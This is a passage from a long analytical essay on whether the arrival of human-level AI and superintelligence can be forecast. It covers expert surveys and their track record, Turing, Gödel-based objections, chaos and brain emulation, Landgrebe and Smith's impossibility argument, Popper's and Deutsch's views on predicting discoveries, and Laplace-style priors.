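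Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same. In 2016, 352 researchers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, 738 researchers gave 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described this as a timeline about eight years shorter, since the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the surveys. The forecasts changed much more in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title adds "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

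The 2023 survey also asked what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. A separate group of 299 respondents considered a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, and 47 percent thought it unlikely. Most researchers in 2023 therefore expected that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come well after human-level AI.

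### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each survey. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025 and includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probabilistic forecasts in scored tournaments. Many of the panel's questions concern the next few years, so the institute can compare forecasts with results.

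The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of AGI from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

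Panellists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and a median date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their median date was 2047.

The dates are conditional, so 2050 is not the year by which the typical expert gives AGI an even chance. The overall chance by 2050 is about:

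0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent.

By 2065 the chance is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it passes 50 percent in about 2057. This is a rough figure, because the calculation multiplies medians from different questions.

This AGI is in some ways an easier target than the HLMI of the 2023 survey, because it excludes physical work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a person. The experts still gave a slightly later date, even though they answered after two and a half years of fast progress. The two surveys asked different groups of people, and the AGI question required a product on the market and a majority of the panel to agree. The panel also answered before METR's October report on Anthropic.

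The institute asks what panellists will agree on because the question needs a rule for settling it and no outside authority can declare that AGI exists. The drawback is that panellists have to predict one another as well as the technology. A panellist who expects a machine to meet the definition in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2040.

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over this approach. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and commentators such as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it.

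Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist sees a 51 percent chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 49 percent chance that nobody will. The average share is then 51 percent, but the most likely share is 100 percent, and the question did not specify which to give. Another panellist might answer 23 percent because they are certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid.

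One of the report's authors defended the method as an established way to reward accuracy when a question has no objective answer. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute nevertheless changed its wording to say that the average expert believes "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that reality most resembles the rapid scenario. The critics were right about the original presentation. Their objection does not apply to the 2026 AGI question, which asked for the probability of a definite event, a majority vote.

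The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could unload dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less had no suitable option. The author replied, fairly, that "best match" covers slower progress too, but labelling an extreme option "slow" may still have influenced what people considered normal.

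### How accurate the panels have been

The institute had run an earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in particular risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants had assigned to the eventual results on three AI benchmarks.

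| Benchmark | Content | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 44% | 20% |

A result should land in the top tenth of a forecaster's range about one time in ten, so one such result is not a serious failure. If the three questions were independent, the chance of all three results landing in the top fifth would be 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. But they were not independent, because better language models raised all three scores, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

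LEAP's forecasters made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of problems on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved 3. The experts did underestimate progress, but a few problems account for much of the error.

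In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Even at METR's old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in early 2027.

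Todd compared several groups in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark results. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

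Todd also scored his own forecasts, including the ones he got wrong. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal amounts of progress. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

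Forecasters underestimated some things, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high.

### The missed forecasts on mathematics

The largest error concerned mathematical research. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected that AI would be able to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals in 22 years, and solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems in 27 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, later than the 2050 date implied by the 2023 survey.

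In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' median date of 2054 was about 28 years too late. That median doesn't rule out success by 2026, but someone who gave an even chance by 2054 would rarely have given a large chance within two years.

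LEAP panellists had disagreed more widely about the same kind of achievement. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30 percent. On this question, a forecast of 81 percent has a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30 percent has a score of 0.49. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. He had expected a wider gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

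Armstrong and Sotala used a famous mathematical conjecture as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The Navier–Stokes solution supports their point, since almost nobody predicted its date, but it also shows that an unpredictable insight can arrive much earlier than experts expect. Experts struggled to judge how much work remained, but that did not mean there was a lot left to do.

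### From short-term scores to long-term forecasts

When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated what AI can do. A forecaster who repeatedly expects too little over one or two years probably has a mistaken view of the current pace, which is a good reason to distrust their longer-range forecasts too. But the many underestimated benchmark results share a few causes, such as the success of reasoning models, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are benchmarks. The benchmarks also measure abilities that computers can easily score, so a panellist could underestimate every result and still be right about AGI if real jobs are much harder to automate.

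The size of any correction is also unclear. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath came true in about one year instead of roughly five. If AGI forecasts are too late by the same number of years, the panel's 2050 becomes about 2046. If they overestimate the wait by the same factor, the panel's 24 years becomes about five, and the date becomes 2031. Scores on questions that resolve within a year or two cannot show which correction is right. They also do not rule out an error in the other direction. Simon and Newell, for example, were far too optimistic about the speed of progress only a few years after computers had begun to prove theorems.

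## Whether forecasts assume a deterministic mind

Every forecast of human-level AI assumes that a machine can do what a human mind does. Forecasts based on growth curves, models and surveys differ only in the dates they give. People often accept this assumption because they think the mind is itself a mechanism that follows laws. Those who doubt that minds are predictable machines therefore sometimes conclude that the forecasts are based on a mistake.

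Calling the brain a mechanism can mean several things. It can mean that each state of the brain fixes the next, which is determinism. It can mean that a computer could calculate what a brain will do, or at least the chances of each thing it might do. Or it can mean only that some program could do the brain's work about as well. Forecasters need the third claim, which could be true even if the other two are false.

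### Turing's comparison with Laplace

Turing compared computers with Laplace's universe in the 1950 paper that contains his forecast for the year 2000. He classed computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His simplest example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. Anyone who knows the wheel's position and what the lever will do can predict every later position. Turing said that such prediction recalled Laplace's view but was "rather nearer to practicability".

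It is more practicable because small errors do not spread. In the universe as a whole, Turing wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The states of a discrete-state machine are too far apart for such a nudge to matter. Suppose a circuit treats any signal above 2.5 volts as a 1 and passes on a fresh 5 volts. A signal that has sagged to 4.6 volts comes out at 5, and the error is gone. (Changing a whole digit is different, and can alter everything that follows.)

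This reliability lets one computer imitate another by calculating what it would do. Turing agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error about one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. But he argued that a computer could still play the imitation game, and gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value an analyser would give for π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among values such as 3.14 (with a probability of 55 percent), 3.15 (19 percent) and 3.13 (15 percent). An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

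Turing's argument therefore requires a computer that reliably follows its program, but not a person whose answers anyone could calculate in advance. He even allowed the program to include an instruction to throw a die and store the result. An observer could not normally tell such a machine from one that used the digits of π instead. He recommended a random element for machines that learn, because a random search can find a good solution without first working through a long stretch of bad ones.

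The following year, in the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing gave an argument that needed a stronger assumption. He reasoned that if brains are a sort of machine, a computer with the right program can behave like a brain. He pointed out that this assumes a brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", and that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum theory ruled this out. Turing had taken that possibility seriously since his youth. At 19 he wrote to a friend's mother that people have a will that can act on atoms in the brain.

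In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reconciles Turing's paper and talk by distinguishing between simulating a particular brain and building something brain-like that can pass the Turing test. Aaronson knows of no place where Turing explicitly drew this distinction, although the example of the differential analyser comes close.

Aaronson thinks nobody yet knows whether an outside observer could scan a living brain without destroying it and predict even the probabilities of what it will do. Known physics is compatible with either answer. The question matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to copy their own mind into a computer, but much less to a company that wants a machine to write software, because that machine does not have to reproduce a particular person's mind.

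### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing also answered what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. He agreed that nobody could write rules telling people what to do in every situation. For example, a driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if both come on together. Some people inferred from this that humans are not machines, since a person who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine.

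The inference is invalid. If it is snowing, it is cold, but a day without snow can still be cold. Turing added that the argument confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts people can know and follow, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People can lack a complete set of rules of conduct while laws of behaviour still govern everything they do.

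Turing thought that no amount of searching would justify the conclusion that there are no complete laws of behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a new number. The program followed exact rules, but an observer had almost no hope of finding them.

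The hand-written rules that Dreyfus criticised were like rules of conduct for thinking. Nobody has to write such rules for a system that learns from examples. Turing expected that the teacher of his "child machine" would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Some critics accept that the mind follows laws but deny that a computer could follow them. Their best-known argument starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded from this that no machine can be a complete model of the mind, and Roger Penrose later defended a version of his argument.

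Suppose a program, F, can prove everything a human mathematician can. Gödel's method yields a statement, G, which amounts to "F never proves G". If F proved G, it would have proved something false. So if F is reliable, it never proves G, and G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, though F cannot prove it. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Penrose's conclusion: "I deduce that I cannot be F after all."

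The argument is weakest where it assumes that F is reliable. The mathematician knows that G is true only by knowing that F never proves a falsehood, and nobody could check this for a program complicated enough to match a person. Turing made a related point in 1950: logicians had proved that every particular machine has limits, but critics had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. People also often give wrong answers, and someone who recognizes a truth that one machine can't prove hasn't outdone every machine, since another might prove it easily.

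*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* offers a weaker reply, that an AI is not the computer but something that uses the computer to exist. This does not avoid the theorem, because a program is at least as limited as the computer that runs it. A better answer is that the theorem has little to do with forecasts. It shows that a consistent machine cannot prove certain true statements, but not how many important problems the machine can solve. It also applies only to consistent systems, and a trained system that makes mistakes is not a consistent set of rules.

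Penrose believes that thought depends on physics no computer could reproduce, but this belief is compatible with determinism. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell et al., 2008) explains that he considered a universe in which one precise mathematical scheme fixes the whole of history. He suspected that no computer could follow such a scheme, because otherwise people could calculate what they were about to do and then do something else.

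Calude and colleagues show that the calculation could fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that no computer can predict the result of every computation before the computation finishes. A computer that could do this would be able to predict the result of its own fastest method, and so reach that result sooner than its fastest method allows, which is a contradiction. So even in a deterministic world with computable laws, nobody can count on calculating their own next act in time. Determinism is also a separate claim from computability, since a determinist can deny that the mind is computable, and someone who believes in real chance can accept that it is computable if a computer can reproduce the right probabilities.

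### Chaos and brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, has long been used to argue that human-level AI is feasible. If a computer could reproduce everything relevant in a brain, it could do whatever the brain does. Human-level AI would then require no more computing power than the simulation. Jeffrey Heninger challenges this argument in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023).

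Heninger first collects estimates of how much computing an emulation would take. They differ mainly in how much detail the simulation has to include.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's estimate of 1958 | 10¹¹ |
| Scaling up from a part such as the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Signals between neurons | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
| Signals, plus some complexity inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
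| Proteins and other small structures | About 10²¹ |
| The brain's energy use | 10²² to 10²³ |
| Random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

The highest figure is 10³² times the lowest. Computing power would have to double about 106 times to cover that gap, which would take more than 200 years at two years per doubling. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all used figures near the low end, assuming that a simulation can ignore most of what happens inside a neuron.

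Chaos may make that assumption false. Neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow large, typically in less than a second. A simulation can leave out fine detail only if the detail averages out at some larger scale. If chaos carries differences from molecules to proteins, then to neurons and behaviour, no such scale exists, and even the best physical copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Heninger also cites the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have known the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. He attributes this partly to a lack of funding.

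An emulated brain that diverges from the original after a second is useless for predicting what that person will say next, but it may be just as good at arithmetic or law. The original brain, restarted from a very slightly different state, would also diverge and would still be a human mind. Divergence alone therefore does not rule out emulation as a route to human-level AI. It would be more serious if leaving out fine detail also changed the general pattern of behaviour, so that the simulation no longer thought like any human. Heninger says it might be possible to sample human-like behaviour from a statistical model of a brain, but he leaves open whether the statistics themselves are stable enough.

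Heninger also suspects that chaos does something useful in the brain, because it occurs in so many places and species. If chaos supplies only unpredictability, a computer can get that from a random-number generator, or from the roulette wheel or supply of radium that Turing suggested in his radio talk. A classical computer might struggle if the brain makes some more specific use of quantum effects. Heninger thinks this is plausible, but most neuroscientists do not.

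He concludes only that people who believed in human-level AI mainly because they expected brain emulation to work should become less confident. That applies to Kurzweil, who favoured scanning the brain, and to some extent to Cotra. It hardly affects forecasts based on task lengths or on the speed of AI research, because they don't use any figure for the brain.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

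The most ambitious recent argument against human-level AI comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, they reason as follows:

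- The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- An emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human neurocognitive system is one.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that brains obey physics and that everything mental is physical, and they do not appeal to a soul or to gaps in physical law. They define a complex system as one that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own parts and boundaries, and never settles into a stable pattern. The second edition of their book, published in 2025, applies the same argument to large language models.

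The latest version, by Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, centres on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process without this property, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent:

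(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, while √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold, but the typical player has about half a percent of the original stake left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a much deeper way, because the patterns themselves keep changing. Machine learning fits a model to past data, and the mathematics guarantees good results only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say this condition is never met with people.

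Landgrebe and Smith are right that nothing guarantees that what a machine has learned will apply to new situations, but a method can work without a guarantee. People have no guarantee that what they learned at school will apply to the rest of their lives either. Landgrebe and Smith respond that brains can react suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But on their own view, the brain is a physical system that does this without a complete predictive model of the world, so a machine might not need one either.

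The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) presses this point in a review of the book. People cope with hurricanes and market crashes by using rough models, not precise predictions, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best of these models. Machines can use rough models too, and if those models aren't good enough for coping, people can't cope either. Simon also distinguishes a model of one hurricane from a model of hurricanes in general. Meteorologists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes do, even if nobody can ever predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land. Similarly, an AGI has to be an intelligent system, but it doesn't have to replicate a particular person.

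Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They show that known mathematical methods fail to predict complex systems, then cite the opinions of eminent physicists to support the claim that no better methods will come. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they rely on heavily describes complex systems as "algorithmic".

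The disagreement depends on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that emulation is the only way. They concede that a computer could in principle simulate a brain if someone supplied the right equations and the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles, but they deny that anyone can obtain these. Developers built chatbots, however, without equations for human conversation. They started with a general-purpose network, adjusted billions of numbers until it predicted text well, then rewarded it for useful answers. Landgrebe and Smith would call the result a partial model of human language, which is fair, but we can learn only from experience how much a partial model can do.

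### Testing the claims against recent results

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model, and AGI is therefore impossible. Six years later, GPT-4.5 fooled most interrogators into thinking it was human in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests. This result refutes the idea that a program needs an explicit theory of dialogue to hold a convincing conversation, but it does not show that a program can keep up a working relationship for years.

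Landgrebe and Smith are sceptical of most other evidence because test questions leak into training data. They point out that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited. This second finding is weaker support for their case than it may seem, because the audit covered problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, so they understated the model's ability.

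The paper proposes a better test, using continually renewed material that developers keep out of training. It predicts that machines will fail this test because they cannot handle sequences absent from their training material. An unsolved mathematical problem is an unusually clean example of such a test because there is no existing solution to leak into training. The AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared a month before the paper, so the prediction, taken literally, is false.

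The Navier–Stokes result is also awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, who treat turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and stress that nobody can compute its flows accurately. The AI settled a deep question about the equations of fluid flow without being able to predict those flows, much as human mathematicians do difficult work on chaotic systems they cannot predict.

Lucas and Penrose thought the human advantage over computers was clearest in mathematics. If mathematicians have a faculty that no computer can share, the problems solved in 2026 did not require it. The proofs do not refute Gödel's theorem or show that a machine understands what it proves, and Penrose could still be right that human understanding is not computable.

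Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger defence for their broader claim. They accept that machines can beat people in closed settings with fixed rules, such as Go. A mathematical proof also has fixed rules, and a computer can check each step, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts and lose little. A computer can't check each step of running a school or caring for a patient at home in this way, and the situation changes while the work goes on. The proofs are little evidence of how well a machine would do there, and no evidence of whether it could have consciousness or a will, which Landgrebe and Smith also deny.

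## Whether discoveries and the acts of a smarter mind can be predicted

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is partly a forecast of discoveries that nobody has made yet, because even if a machine could do everything a mind does, somebody would still have to find out how to build it. A forecast of what happens afterwards has to allow for a machine that thinks of things people have not. Sceptics of both kinds of forecast argue that nobody can foresee the content of knowledge they do not have.

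### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the argument about discoveries in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from scientific laws. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, follows Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
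2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, quotes Popper's reason for it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper found this convincing but admitted it was not a logical proof. He said he had a formal proof elsewhere, about predictors that try to predict their own results.

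McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who used the best knowledge of his day to predict that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

The physicist David Deutsch gave another example to the interviewer Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Someone predicting the future of energy in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could supply energy. Even if this person had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, Deutsch adds, they might have predicted that it would replace much of the world's coal and oil by mid-century and so prevent global warming. That forecast would also have failed, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would turn people against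 nuclear power.

Deutsch's conclusion is stronger than Popper's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he separates prediction, which draws conclusions from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He holds that if new knowledge will significantly affect an event, no good explanation can predict the event or even give its probability. On this view, an astronomer can predict where Mars will be next year, provided nobody interferes with the planet, but giving AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 is prophecy.

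Popper accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He claimed to refute historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the events they predict. His argument therefore allows conditional forecasts, such as Genewein and colleagues' estimate of how much computing power will grow if present trends continue. It applies more strongly to predicted dates for superintelligence, because its arrival probably depends on new knowledge more than most events do. How much more is disputed, since some forecasters think that larger training runs and more research of the present kind will be enough to produce it.

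Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. It compares him to a professor who tells students they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, just as Popper's doesn't show that any surprising knowledge is coming.

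The same article accepts that history is full of discoveries nobody foresaw and predicts more of them. This record is a good reason to believe Popper's second step, but the support comes from experience, not logic. Anyone who relies on it is already forecasting that discoveries will continue, though not what they will be.

The third step is also too strong. New knowledge can influence history strongly without influencing every part of it, so people who can't foresee all the important developments may still foresee some of them. To rule out a particular forecast, a critic has to show that unforeseen knowledge is likely to upset it. Malthus's forecast was vulnerable because it assumed that farming would hardly improve, whereas a forecast that machines will eventually match people is vulnerable because it assumes that research will succeed.

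### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he took from Popper. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it was already inventing it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists essentially of a radically new concept.

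The word "radically" matters because people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. MacIntyre answers that the idea was new but not radically new, since people already had the ideas of a bird and a machine and only had to combine them. He adds that the novelist Jules Verne foretold such inventions without rational grounds for expecting them.

Erik Larson, who has founded AI companies and wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses the example of the wheel to argue against forecasts of AGI. In a 2023 interview with Moritz, *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, he argued that if people knew how AGI works, they would already have it. Without that knowledge, he said, nobody can tell whether it is 30 years away, 300 years away or impossible. He was willing to extrapolate from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but not to a machine with general intelligence.

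This argument works only if AGI resembles the wheel more than the flying machine. The idea of a machine that does people's work combines two familiar ideas, and forecasters can describe what the machine would do without knowing how. The AI Impacts survey, for example, defined HLMI by the tasks it could perform and how cheaply. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that people would find a way to move a heavy load with half as many workers, without inventing the wheel. The Mises Wire article gives the real example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make one.

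Larson could reply that the method for building AGI will require a radically new concept, even if the goal does not. That may be true, and it would make the date very uncertain. But engineers have not always needed a blueprint in his sense. The developers of ChatGPT had no theory of conversation to work from, and Larson conceded to Moritz that ChatGPT was a surprise. It is also hard to see why not knowing the blueprint should lead us to expect a late date rather than an early one.

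He also uses the example of the wheel against Good's intelligence explosion. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann for the view that a machine cannot design a better machine unless it already contains the plan or proceeds at random. That view allows for random search, which is all Good's argument requires.

MacIntyre also argued that no program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove within ten years. Such a program, he thought, would need a general procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for arithmetic. But a forecaster does not have to classify every statement, or be certain about any of them. Some LEAP panellists thought AI would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and others thought it unlikely, and they all made their forecasts without having the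 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

MacIntyre allows that scholars can explain how often discoveries occur, even though nobody can predict their content. A forecaster who can explain the rate has some basis for projecting it. Kurzweil's gas analogy relies on a similar distinction, and the price of computing fell for decades because of inventions nobody could have described in advance. Deutsch could answer that a trend explains nothing and may end at any time, as von Foerster's population curve did. This is a good reason not to trust a trend fully, but it doesn't show that every probability is worthless. Moravec's hardware forecast, for example, was about right after 25 years.

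Forecasts of particular discoveries have been much less accurate. The surveyed researchers' mistaken forecasts about mathematics support Popper's and Deutsch's warning, at least in practice.

### Seventy years without success

Laplace devised a way to estimate the chance of an event from nothing but the number of times it has or hasn't happened. Suppose that researchers have the same chance of building human-level AI every year, that nobody knows this chance, and that every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. After n years of failure, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another failure next year at:

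(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

By 2026, 70 years had passed since the Dartmouth conference. Counting all of them as failures, the chance of ten more is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, or about 88 percent.

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12 percent. The calculation does not describe how the machine will work, so it avoids the problem of describing the wheel. Deutsch would still object. He told Walker that the future is never like the past, and that calling the two "approximately" alike does not fix this kind of reasoning.

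Even for someone who accepts the reasoning, 12 percent is weak evidence, because it depends heavily on when the count begins and other starting dates can also be defended. Starting in 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, gives 189 years of failure and a chance of 5 percent. Starting in 2012, when neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests, gives 14 years of failure and a chance of 40 percent.

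The starting assumption is also implausible. Before any research has been done, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is more optimistic than even the Dartmouth organisers were. After that, the only evidence it uses is that nobody has succeeded, so it would give the same 12 percent whether the best machine in 2026 could barely add or could do most of a programmer's job.

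Laplace knew about this last weakness. Assuming the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he used the rule to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes day and night.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, who was then at Open Philanthropy, refined the method in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. He replaced the 50 percent chance in the first year with a much smaller one, based partly on how rarely ambitious research projects succeed. If the first-year chance is p, the chance of success in the next year after n failures becomes:

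1 ÷ (1/p + n).

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred about 1/300. After 70 years of failure, this reduces the chance of success in the next ten years from 12 percent to 2.6 percent.

Davidson also tried measuring effort in years of work by researchers, or in computing power, instead of calendar years. This raises the estimate because the field has grown. If the number of researchers has always doubled every ten years, the next ten years will contain about as much research as all previous years combined. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

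He meant these figures as a starting point for people who had not yet considered how close machines were to AGI. Direct evidence, such as METR's findings at Anthropic, should quickly outweigh a calculation based on the number of years without success. The calculation is more useful as a check on someone who claims to know nothing about the date yet is almost certain that AGI will not arrive soon.

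### Vinge's opaque wall

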